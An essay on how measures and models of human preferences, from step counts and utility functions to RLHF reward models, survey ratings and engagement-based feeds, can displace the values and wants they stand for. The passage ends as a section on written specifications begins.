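# Whether models and measures of human preferences can displace what they represent

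## What is measured, what is meant, and four ways one can replace the other

A model or measure of human preferences is a formal stand-in for what people want, such as a rating, opinion scale, utility function, engagement count or customer profile. Organisations use them because wants are hard to observe, while numbers are easy to store, compare and act on. Economists built much of the theory behind them, sociologists have documented how rankings affect the institutions they rank, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now train systems to raise scores fitted to people's judgements. People in all these fields have raised similar worries that the stand-in takes over the role of what it represents, and that people lose some control over their own affairs when it does.

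### A step counter and the health it stands for

Suppose a woman with a desk job buys a step counter because she wants to be healthier. In *Value Capture*, a philosophical study of how metrics change people, Nguyen (2024) describes what health can mean: feeling good in one's body, doing complex physical tasks in comfort, and losing the clumsiness that comes from long hours at a laptop. Health in this sense is a value, something a person or group thinks matters. Such values are often rich, partly unstated and still developing. Philosophers also use "value" for what ought to be promoted in the world, regardless of who wants it. The first, everyday sense is closer to a working definition from technology design that Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) cite in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*: "what is important to people in their lives".

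A preference is narrower. It ranks one option over another, such as walking to work over taking the bus. A person may keep the preference to herself, state it in a survey, or leave others to infer it from what she does. It could come from quite different values, such as health, saving the bus fare, or a dislike of crowds. According to *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026), most widely used AI systems nonetheless rest on the assumption that a system which behaves as people prefer will also act in line with their values.

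The step count is a proxy for health, a measurable stand-in for something hard to measure. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* distinguishes several ways a proxy can differ from what it stands for. It can leave out features that matter, weigh the right features too crudely, or measure something else that rises and falls with them. Neth treats steps as one of the many factors that make up health, so the count leaves out the others. One could also call steps a mere correlate of health, since few people want them for their own sake.

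Step count is a relatively good proxy for health. *Daily steps and health outcomes in adults* (2025), a review of 57 studies that measured steps with devices, found that people who took 7,000 steps a day had a 47% lower risk of death over the study periods than people who took 2,000. The risk of death, dementia and falls fell more slowly beyond about 5,000 to 7,000 steps. These studies are observational, and healthier people may just walk more, but either way the count is informative about health.

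A proxy becomes a target when someone sets out to raise it. The effect depends on optimisation pressure, which is how hard a person or process searches for options that score higher. A woman who adds a lunchtime walk to raise her step count searches very little, and her health probably improves too. Office step competitions lead people to search more widely. *Fitbit Users Are Finding Creative Ways to Cheat* (Wieczner, 2016) describes employees who strapped their trackers to power tools, ceiling fans and dogs; a dog can log 13,000 to 30,000 steps a day. Sixth Tone's *The Gadget That Boosts Your Step Count While You Nap* reports that online shops in China sold a cradle for a few dollars that swings a phone and adds 6,000 to 7,000 steps an hour. The counters work as they always did, but people have found ways to raise the count without walking.

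### How preferences become numbers

Putting a number on a preference takes more theory than counting steps, which are physical. In the simplest case, a person must be able to compare any two options (completeness), and her comparisons must never run in a circle (transitivity). For any finite set of options, one can then assign numbers so that she always prefers the option with the higher number. Economists call such an assignment an ordinal utility function. It records only the order of the options, so 1, 2 and 1,000 serve as well as 1, 2 and 3.

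One can measure the distances between options by offering gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, by Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson, uses the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. One offers her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and varies the odds until she no longer minds which she gets. If that happens at a three-in-four chance of Cardiff, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok is then at 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or at 4 if they are set at 1 and 5, and both scales represent the same preferences.

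In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved when this procedure works. Their theorem concerns preferences among lotteries and uses four axioms:

- Completeness: she can rank any two lotteries, or rate them equal.
- Transitivity: if she ranks C at least as high as B, and B at least as high as A, she ranks C at least as high as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
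- Independence: if she ranks B at least as high as A, she still does so after someone mixes the same third prize, with the same probability, into both.

A person's preferences satisfy all four exactly when there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which differ in the same way between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

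The theorem applies only to preferences that satisfy its axioms, and people's preferences do not always do so. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the kind of problem that shows this in the early 1950s. In one example, a ticket is drawn from 100 numbered tickets. One option pays $2,400 whatever happens. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the certain $2,400. When the payment on tickets 35 to 100 is removed from both options, many of the same people switch to the option with the $2,500 prize, although both options changed in the same way. This pair of choices violates independence, so no utility function can represent the choices as maximising expected utility. Yet plenty of people who choose this way see nothing irrational in it on reflection. Completeness is doubtful too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks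 whether anyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty.

The theorem has two further limits that matter for displacement. First, it does not show that anyone has a utility function in their head. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains, one can start from utilities and work out what a person should prefer, or start from preferences and derive the utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern start from preferences, so if a person changes her mind about Bangkok, the number must be corrected to match her new preference. Second, the theorem does not make one person's numbers comparable with another's. Two travellers can have identical utilities for all three cities while one finds Cardiff thrilling and the other finds it barely tolerable.

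### The Bradley–Terry model

In practice, few people who build preference models offer anyone lotteries. A preference model is a formal description that predicts which options people will prefer, usually by giving each option a score, and the usual way to fit one is to ask people many times which of two things they like better. The standard formula comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

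P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here P(A over B) is the probability that A wins the comparison, and rA and rB are the scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, so only the gap between them has meaning.

Suppose 100 colleagues vote on a shared lunch, and 75 choose peanut satay (A) over vegetable curry (B). The odds are three to one. The formula then requires exp(rA − rB) = 3, so the gap is ln 3, or about 1.1. The 25 who voted for curry may find it slightly nicer, or they may be allergic to peanuts. The gap is 1.1 either way, because the only thing that enters the formula is the share of votes. If satay is worth one unit to each of its supporters and costs each opponent one unit, it comes out 50 units ahead. If it costs each opponent 100 units, it comes out 2,425 behind. (Such a sum presupposes a common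 scale between people, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not supply.)

The model's origin helps explain the blind spot. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes its original use, estimating players' abilities from their wins and losses. A player's ability is fixed and the result of each game is partly luck, so a player who wins three games in four is probably somewhat better than her opponent, and her win rate measures how much. In the lunch vote there may be no luck at all. The 75% comes from people who disagree, but the model treats their disagreement as noise around one shared opinion.

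When choices are noisy in the way the formula assumes, how often someone chooses an option carries information about how strongly she prefers it. *ResponseRank* (2025) argues that a larger difference in utility pushes the probability of a choice closer to 0 or 1, so someone who wavers between two options reveals that she values them similarly. The disagreement is about how often real data fit this assumption, and it matters most in AI training, where the scores shape a model's behavior as well as describe preferences.

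### How RLHF turns scores into a training target

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to score well on a model of people's judgements. As Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers first train a language model, a system that generates text, to follow instructions. They then show people pairs of its answers, record which answer each person prefers, and fit a reward model, which is a preference model whose score becomes the training target. They fit it with the Bradley–Terry formula, adjusting it so that preferred answers score higher than rejected ones. Finally, the language model writes new answers, and the reward model scores them, so no person needs to judge them. The training algorithm shifts the language model towards answers with higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.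 The reward model is thus a proxy under optimisation pressure, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading its raw score as an absolute utility.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that the comparisons leave out the information training most needs, which is how much better one answer is than another. Correcting a spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice each make an answer win nearly every comparison, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives both changes the same score gap. In their example, one AI model fixes a medical error, worth 100 units, and a rival improves the style of two other answers, worth 0.2 units each. The rival wins two of the three comparisons. They prove that no algorithm given only wins and losses can always pick the best model, even when it serves only one party's preferences. Repeating each comparison many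 times might recover some of the missing information, but real datasets usually contain one judgement per pair.

Whitfill and Slocum also collected more than 25,000 judgements in which people stated how much they would pay to swap the worse of two answers for the better one. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain comparisons. This is some evidence that comparisons lose information about how strong people's preferences are. But the test favours the model trained on the kind of number it had to predict, and nobody had to pay the amount they stated, so I think the theorem is the firmer result.

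When the comparisons come from many people, it is also unclear whose preferences the score expresses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling judgements does not recover a neutral "human preference". The single score works as a hidden voting rule, which depends on whom the developers sampled and how they fitted the model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that nobody can work out from pairwise choices alone how preferences vary across the people who made them, because that requires rankings of three or more answers. The individual judgements are also imperfect. People make them under instructions and time pressure, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they may reward a confident but wrong answer.

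### Four kinds of displacement

These flaws do not amount to displacement, which happens when a representation takes over a role that belonged to what it represents. Displacement has four forms, depending on the role.

A proxy can replace a value in decisions, when someone acts on the proxy instead of the value. Sixth Tone reports that Guangdong University of Foreign Studies announced it would require students to log at least 10,000 steps a day on their phones. The university presumably cared about fitness, but the rule depends only on the step count. An hour of swimming without a phone adds nothing to that count, and a student can meet the requirement without exercising by leaving her phone in a cradle that swings it.

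A proxy replaces what it represents in a person's aims when the person adopts it as a goal. Nguyen describes a relative's long European holiday with two friends who wore step counters. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not reached the day's step total. No institution required this of them. Nguyen calls this process value capture, in which a simplified external expression of value comes to dominate a person's or group's reasoning.

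Conformity occurs when people change until the model fits them. American law schools once pursued different missions, such as academic research, corporate practice or service to poor communities nearby. Nguyen draws on the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who found that after the magazine *US News and World Report* began to rank the schools, most of them abandoned their distinctive missions and reorganised admissions and teaching around the ranking formula. The formula gives the most weight to the grades and test scores of incoming students and the employment rate of graduates. It had described the varied schools badly, but it came to describe them better because they dropped much of what it left out. People can conform without changing their aims. An administrator may despise the ranking and still chase it, because a school that falls in the ranking loses donations and applicants.

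A model replaces a person in standing when others consult the model instead of the person. Collecting human judgements for RLHF is expensive; Lambert puts even a smaller contract at about $500,000. Many teams new to the method therefore collect none, and use feedback from another AI system or a reward model that someone else has trained. The people who will use the new system could state their own preferences about its answers, but these teams instead consult a model fitted to other people's judgements.

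### The correction test

Displacement is distinct from inaccuracy and simplification, though easy to confuse with them. A tracker that counts steps while its owner rides a motorcycle is inaccurate, but an owner who knows this can subtract those steps. Nor does accuracy prevent displacement, since the friends on holiday would have missed the opera even with a perfect counter. Simplification is harmless in itself. Every proxy leaves things out, and a woman who knows that her counter ignores swimming can use it for years without giving up swimming.

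Delegation is harder to separate from displacement, because the person hands over the role on purpose. Nguyen describes someone who aims at a step count for a few months, then asks whether it has made him happier and his body more capable. Depending on the answer, he keeps the target, adds others, or drops it. He has delegated the daily decision but kept the authority to take it back. Initial consent is not enough for delegation, since Nguyen counts people as captured by a metric even when they adopted it knowingly and willingly.

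These cases differ in whether the thing represented can still correct its representation. A person can correct a score if she can notice a mismatch by some means other than the score, and if her noticing changes the score or how people use it. The woman with the desk job does this when her knees hurt and she lowers her target. The swimmer at the university can see that the count is wrong about her, but her knowledge changes nothing unless someone with power over the rule listens.

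The ability of those being measured to correct the measure is often a matter of degree. One law school cannot change the ranking formula by objecting to it, though many schools acting together might. Chatbot users can often press a thumbs-down button, and Lambert notes that some applications use these responses to train later models while others use them only to compare models. The button therefore lets users help correct the model only in some products, and they usually cannot tell which ones.

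Conformity is the most awkward case for the test. Once a school has remade itself to suit the formula, it may have no complaints left, and a check for unresolved objections would find nothing wrong. The same problem arises with people who have adapted their preferences to narrow circumstances, which Li raises as a difficulty for any attempt to infer well-being from satisfied preferences. The test therefore has to be whether the school could have objected with some effect while it still had a mission that the formula ignored.

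## Whether choices, clicks and ratings reveal what people want

Nobody can observe a preference directly, so anyone who models preferences has to infer them, usually from what people choose, what they click on, or how they answer when asked. The inference always needs an assumption about how those choices, clicks or answers relate to what people want. Economists have argued about that assumption as it applies to choices since the 1930s, and psychologists and political scientists have tested it for answers since the 1960s. Both bodies of work are relevant to the ratings and clicks that technology companies now collect.

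### Revealed preference

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson set out to remove utility from economics. Most economists then doubted that anyone could measure utility, and Samuelson thought this left economics on weak foundations. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes how he tried to derive the laws of consumer demand from observable choices alone. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that older models started from preferences and derived choices, while revealed preference theory starts from choices and treats a preference ordering as a formal description of them.

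This works only if the choices are consistent. Under Samuelson's condition, the weak axiom, a person who picks soup when she could have had salad will not pick salad on another day when she could have had soup. Hendrik Houthakker strengthened the condition in 1950 to rule out longer cycles, such as soup over salad, salad over stew, and stew over soup. He showed that people who meet the stronger condition buy as if they were maximising a utility function. Although the programme began as an attempt to eliminate utility, Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. Economists now use functions of this kind to predict choices they have not observed.

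An encyclopedia entry, *Revealed Preference*, calls a preference inferred from choices an "as if" preference, which need not be the chooser's true one. Some economists make the stronger claim that a preference in economics is nothing more than a pattern in choices. If they are right, a complete record of someone's choices can't misrepresent her preferences, and it makes no sense to worry that the record might displace them.

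Beck sets out two common arguments against the bolder claim. One is that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows what the chooser believes. In an example he takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. An observer who concludes that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will predict her next meal badly. The other argument is that economists use preferences to explain choices, and a pattern of choices cannot cause itself. Thoma defends the bolder claim partly because it lets economists stay neutral about psychology. Beck replies that they can stay just as neutral if they treat preferences as mental states defined by what they cause, whatever goes on inside the head. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, likewise compare preferences to electrons, which scientists cannot see but have good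 reason to think real.

The argument from belief is the more damaging one for this subject. Someone who clicks on a headline about her home town and lands on an advertisement is in Sam's position, and a log of clicks records that she clicked but not what she expected to find.

### One choice, several motives

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen raised a problem that remains even when the observer knows everything the chooser believes. *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) discusses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if neither confesses than if both do. Suppose both stay silent because each thinks it wrong to betray a partner. An observer who infers preferences from choices will conclude that each prefers the outcome of staying silent. In fact, each would rather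 have the shorter sentence that confessing would bring, but is following a moral rule.

Four years later, in *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen named this kind of motive. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, identify the essay's core as a distinction between narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. A person moved by sympathy feels worse when someone else suffers, so helping also brings her relief. A person moved by commitment acts because she thinks something is right, even if she expects that another available option would leave her better off. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) cites Sen's remark that a person who chooses may be balancing several concerns, and that her own welfare need not be the only one.

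A nurse who stays an hour after her shift may want the overtime pay, be unable to bear leaving a frightened patient, or think that a nurse owes it to her patients. The hospital's records show the same hour in all three cases. But if the hospital abolishes overtime pay, only the nurse who wanted the money goes home on time, so a manager who has inferred the wrong motive will misunderstand her and wrongly predict what she will do.

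Economists can answer that a preference should cover everything that moves a person, including duty. On that definition nobody ever chooses against their preferences, but economists can no longer infer that a person is better off with what she chose. Sen objected to using one ranking to represent both what a person chooses and what is good for her. He suggested that people also rank their own preference rankings, as when a smoker wishes he disliked cigarettes. Sen (2005), in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, went further and argued that people can reasonably follow rules that do not serve any goal of their own, even an unselfish one.

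Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms. In one of his examples, a dinner guest politely takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. She chooses nothing over that apple in the first case and the apple over nothing in the second, which violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, although her behaviour makes sense. Treating "the last apple" and "one of two apples" as different options restores consistency, but an observer needs to know about her manners to see that this description is right. If any difference between two situations could count, no behaviour could ever be inconsistent.

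### Why more behavioural data does not settle the matter

Sen's dinner guest knows what she is doing, but people also make mistakes, which makes it harder to infer what they want from what they choose. In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) ask whether an observer can separate what someone wants from how badly she pursues it. They represent an agent as a reward function R, which scores outcomes by how much she wants them, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour, including any errors she tends to make. The observer sees only her policy π, which specifies what she does in every situation, and has to find a planner and reward function for which p(R) = π.

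"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that for any reward function, some planner (a way of turning goals into actions) fits the observed behaviour. A woman who sets her alarm for six every morning and sleeps until eight may want to get up at six and be bad at it. But her behaviour also fits a woman who wants to set an alarm and sleep through it, and does so perfectly, one who wants the opposite of everything she does and fails every time, or one who wants nothing and acts from fixed habit.

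Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, if one measures an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For any explanation that fits, a short, fixed addition to its program can compute what the agent does and then define her reward as doing exactly that. So the absurd explanations are always within a small constant of the simplest one in length. The sensible explanation will probably be longer, because it has to describe her actual weaknesses in detail.

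Preferences can still be known despite this result. People infer each other's wants all the time because they share assumptions about what a mistake looks like. For example, they take the woman's groan at eight o'clock as a sign that she overslept. The theorem shows that those assumptions can't be derived from the behaviour itself, however much of it one records. Talking is behaviour too, so even "I wish I'd got up" is evidence only if one assumes that people mostly mean what they say.

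### Answers people make up when asked

Choices, clicks and ratings often reveal what people want, but people also give sincere answers to questions on which they have no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse examined interviews in which the same Americans answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, including whether the government should leave matters such as housing and electric power to private business. Answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart, whereas they should have agreed less if opinions had been drifting slowly. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Converse concluded that a minority held firm views on such questions while the rest answered almost at random. He called the random answers non-attitudes.

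Christopher Achen (1975) argued instead, in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, that vague questions can make steady opinions look unsteady. Once he corrected for this, most people's attitudes looked fairly stable. But vague questions can't explain everything. For *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs*, George Bishop and colleagues (1980) asked people in the Cincinnati area about a nonexistent "Public Affairs Act", and about a third gave an opinion.

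Other people do have something to go on when they answer, but they put the preference together on the spot, and the question affects how. Psychologists call these constructed preferences. The best-known evidence comes from experiments with gambles that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic began to publish in 1971, in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. A typical pair looks like this:

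- Safe bet: a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, and a 1 in 36 chance of losing $1.
- Long shot: an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, and a 25 in 36 chance of losing $1.50.

The safe bet pays (35 × 4 − 1) / 36 = $3.86 on average and the long shot pays (11 × 16 − 25 × 1.50) / 36 = $3.85. Many people choose the safe bet, but when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, many of them name a higher price for the long shot, say $6 against $3.80. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this every time they had chosen the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little, while people who choose between the bets focus more on the chance of winning.

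These answers can cost money. Suppose a woman with these prices owns the long shot. A trader offers her the safe bet for it, and she accepts because she prefers the safe bet. He then buys the safe bet from her for $3.80 and sells her back the long shot for $6, if she is willing to pay what she would have asked. She now owns what she started with and is $2.20 poorer. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the effect would vanish with real money and better controls, but it did not (*Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, 1979). A utility function fitted to this woman's choices will score the safe bet higher, while one fitted to her prices will score the long shot higher, even though both sets of data are accurate.

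### What the ratings behind AI systems contain

Developers who use RLHF, which trains AI systems on people's judgements, rely on answers of this kind. In *Position*, a conference paper on whether such judgements are preferences at all, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested them with the tools of survey research. They needed data in which the same person had rated identical or closely similar items, which is rare, and found it in two datasets. In PRISM, people from 75 countries talked with chatbots and scored the answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were on a scale from 0 to 100.

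Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM to test whether ratings were stable over time. When the same person rated two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by 15 points or more in 20% of pairs. The researchers then examined 44 such cases in which the prompt, answer and AI model were identical. One person had scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Four others looked like carelessness, and one looked like a real but unsettled view. In one case classed as a constructed preference, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which can seem balanced or evasive.

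These proportions describe ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues selected because they were inconsistent, so the proportions do not show that most ratings are non-attitudes. The researchers also judged partly from the subject matter whether a person could plausibly have a preference about it, which helps explain why they classified every inconsistent rating of a greeting as a non-attitude.

Ratings in PluriHarms can change when a request is reworded. For three pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Averaging over many people removes only some of this instability. For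 two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points, yet the averages were 48 and 49. The two reactor requests averaged 80 and 65, so the wording affected the group average as well as individual ratings.

Treating consistent and inconsistent raters alike can affect which requests developers classify as harmful. To measure consistency, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the requests into themes such as privacy or harm to children, then compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they would vary in a random selection of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the raters judged content 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. In the paper's simulated panels of five raters, leaving out the inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6%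 of requests.

The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, although the paper's summary presents them as the shift that filtering produces. If the halves are about the same size, dropping one moves the overall average by only about half as much. An appendix counts 17 requests whose verdicts flip when the panels contain only consistent raters and 11 when they contain only inconsistent ones, but it doesn't show how these counts produce the 18.6% figure. PluriHarms has 150 requests, so 17 flips would be about 11%, and the 18.6% may come from adding the two counts.

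The measure of consistency has a larger problem: it compares ratings of different requests on the same theme, and some requests about privacy really are worse than others. Someone who carefully tells mild cases from severe ones will look less consistent than someone who calls everything about privacy dangerous. The link between consistency and strictness might therefore be partly a product of the measure. The repeated greetings and reworded requests are better evidence that some ratings carry little information about what people want, although they come from a small number of items. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models, but they show that checking is cheap. Repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 rating project would cost about $250.

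### What people say when they can use their own words

A rating can also be stable and still mean something different from what developers assume. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may understand "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Each can apply their own reading consistently, so no consistency test will reveal the difference.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) found this sort of difference in another part of PRISM. Before rating any answers, PRISM's 1,500 participants had written a few sentences on how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter of people. But those who asked for truthfulness wanted different things, including sourced claims, expert opinion and unpopular views. People also disagreed about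 whether AI systems should seem human and whether they should have strict safety limits. Many distinguished between what a system should do by default and what it should do on request, a distinction they can't express by choosing between two answers.

The answers averaged 40 words, so someone who left out truthfulness may have thought of something else first. Sorting the answers also took judgement, and two human coders reached an agreement of 0.49, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The percentages are therefore imprecise, but the disagreement about what truthfulness means doesn't depend on them.

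Ratings may mainly record something other than agreement with an answer's values. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, which introduces the Re3Culture dataset, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) examined the written reasons that PRISM participants gave for their preferences in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the feedback mentioned agreement with the answer's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% mentioned factual accuracy. The share mentioning values did not rise steadily as the two answers differed more in the values they expressed. From the most similar quarter of pairs to the most different, the shares were 5.7%, 15.5%, 13.9% and 10.4%.

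An AI classifier sorted the reasons, and people don't always write down everything that influenced them. The result also depends on what counts as a value, because Yao and colleagues count factual accuracy separately, while Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat truthfulness as a value, and the most popular one. Even so, the figures weaken the case for treating preferences as a stand-in for values, which is common. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 94 papers on value alignment, 82% of which did this.

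A person's answer may not reveal her values either. In one example from Yao and colleagues, a participant in Singapore and one in China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The first cared about accurate and verifiable information, and the second about public safety and social order. They might well disagree about a true report that could start a panic.

### Clicks and the time people wish they had back

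Online platforms mostly infer what people want from what they click on and how long they stay, instead of asking them, and rank content accordingly. This amounts to revealed preference theory on a very large scale. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2022), examines what goes wrong even when a platform sincerely wants its users to be happy. In the paper's model, a user has an impulsive side, which takes the next item whenever it is tempting, and a reflective side, which weighs the item against other uses of her time. The reflective side decides whether to open the app, but the impulsive side can keep her there after the reflective side would have stopped.

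A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. A woman opens a feed for news of her friends. Each post about them is worth 2 units to her, and reading any post takes time that she values at 1 unit. She wants to stop after the last worthwhile post, but after that post and each later one, she reads another with probability p. On average, she reads p / (1 − p) extra posts.

| Worthwhile posts | Chance of reading one more | Average posts read | Net benefit |
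|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 11 | 9 |
| 10 | 90% | 19 | 1 |
| 10 | 95% | 29 | −9 |
| 20 | 50% | 21 | 19 |

If the platform makes its posts more tempting, raising the chance from 50% to 90%, she reads eight more posts and loses nearly all the benefit. If it finds ten more posts that she cares about, she reads ten more and her benefit doubles. Someone who counted only posts read would see two similar successes. If the platform pushes the chance up to 95%, her reflective side does better by staying away, so a long rise in engagement can end with her suddenly quitting. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan derive the same pattern in their fuller model. More engagement can go with more or less well-being, depending on what the platform changed to get it.

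There is experimental evidence that the impulsive side matters. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave people a tool to limit their own future screen time and found that it reduced their use substantially. A person with no conflict between her two sides would have little reason to set such limits. The paper's economic model attributes 31% of social media use to self-control problems, but this figure depends more on the model's assumptions than the basic finding does.

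Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared clicks with stated wishes on Twitter, now called X. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and used a browser extension to collect about ten tweets from each person's algorithmic feed, which favoured tweets that the algorithm predicted the person would respond to. They also collected about ten of the newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in a mixed order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like them.

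Participants judged that 62% of the political tweets in the ranked feed expressed anger, against 52% in the chronological one. The figures for hostility towards the other political side were 46% and 38%. Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that the algorithm had picked, so engagement carried some information about what they wanted, but they did not prefer the political tweets it had picked. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the collected tweets by what people said they wanted, anger and hostility fell. The re-ranking also tended to remove tweets from the other political side, which could leave people hearing mostly from those who agree with them.

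Milli and colleagues' study shows that stated wishes and clicks differ for the same people and the same tweets, but it can't establish that the stated wishes are right and the clicks are wrong. People may say in a survey that they want calm and informative tweets because that is the respectable answer, and the same people might be bored by a feed based on what they said. The platform chose to rank by engagement, which decided for its users which of the two their feeds would follow.

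### If the preference is made in the asking

This evidence can support the more radical conclusion that if people form their preferences when someone asks, there may be no earlier preference for a rating or a click to displace. There would only be different methods of asking, which produce different results. Ghafouri and colleagues come close to this view when they write that in many domains the preference doesn't exist before the question.

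The objection is right in some cases. The person who scored the same greeting at 10, 50 and 100 almost certainly had no preference about it, so there was no preference for a score to displace.

It is much less convincing as a general claim, because something stable exists before people are asked and rules out most of the possible answers. In PluriHarms, a question about where the head of Goldman Sachs went to college got an average harm rating of 6, while two differently worded reactor requests got 80 and 65. The difference in wording moved the average by 15 points, much less than the gap of about 60 or more between the subjects. Most raters' scores also varied less within a theme than a random selection of their own ratings would. Preference reversals show a similar limit. Lichtenstein and Slovic got them with bets of nearly equal value, and nobody expects people to waver in the same way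 between winning $4 and winning $400.

That leaves open the close and contested cases, where developers most need human judgement. People's general values don't settle these cases either. Yao and colleagues used people's answers to a standard questionnaire about values to predict which of two values they would put first in a concrete situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

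A preference that forms only when someone is asked about it can still be their own if they stand by it afterwards. A widow who has never thought about burial or cremation may form a preference only when the undertaker raises the question. If she still stands by it a year later, knowing what the alternatives were, it is her preference. From then on, a funeral company that consulted a profile of similar widows instead of her would be displacing that preference.

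Endorsement is also an answer to a question, so wording can affect it, and a feed that alters someone's views may also alter what she later endorses. Asking in several ways and showing people where their answers conflict helps with the wording problem but doesn't always resolve the conflict. When Lichtenstein and Slovic pointed out the reversals to some of their participants, some changed an answer, while others insisted on keeping both. Those who kept both may have no single ranking of the two bets for a model to represent.

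Regret gives more direct evidence of a mismatch between what people choose and what they want. A woman who puts down her phone at midnight and wishes she had stopped at ten is judging her choice by a separate standard, which would make no sense if her preference were nothing more than what she did. But a lack of regret proves little, because people get used to things. People also regret sensible decisions that turned out badly, so regret isn't always evidence of a mismatch.

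People can endorse or regret an answer only if they find out what came of it. The woman with the phone knows how she spent her evening, but the people who rate answers for RLHF usually don't see what a model learned from their scores, so they have nothing to endorse or regret. The same is true of the person who rated the greeting. She didn't lose a preference, but she might have said that she had no opinion, and the rating scale recorded one anyway.

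## The gap between a written specification and the values behind it

People who delegate a task can't answer every question that comes up while it is being done, so they write a specification, which is an explicit statement, in words, rules or a formula, of what to pursue. They write it with certain cases in mind, but it will also apply to cases they never thought of.

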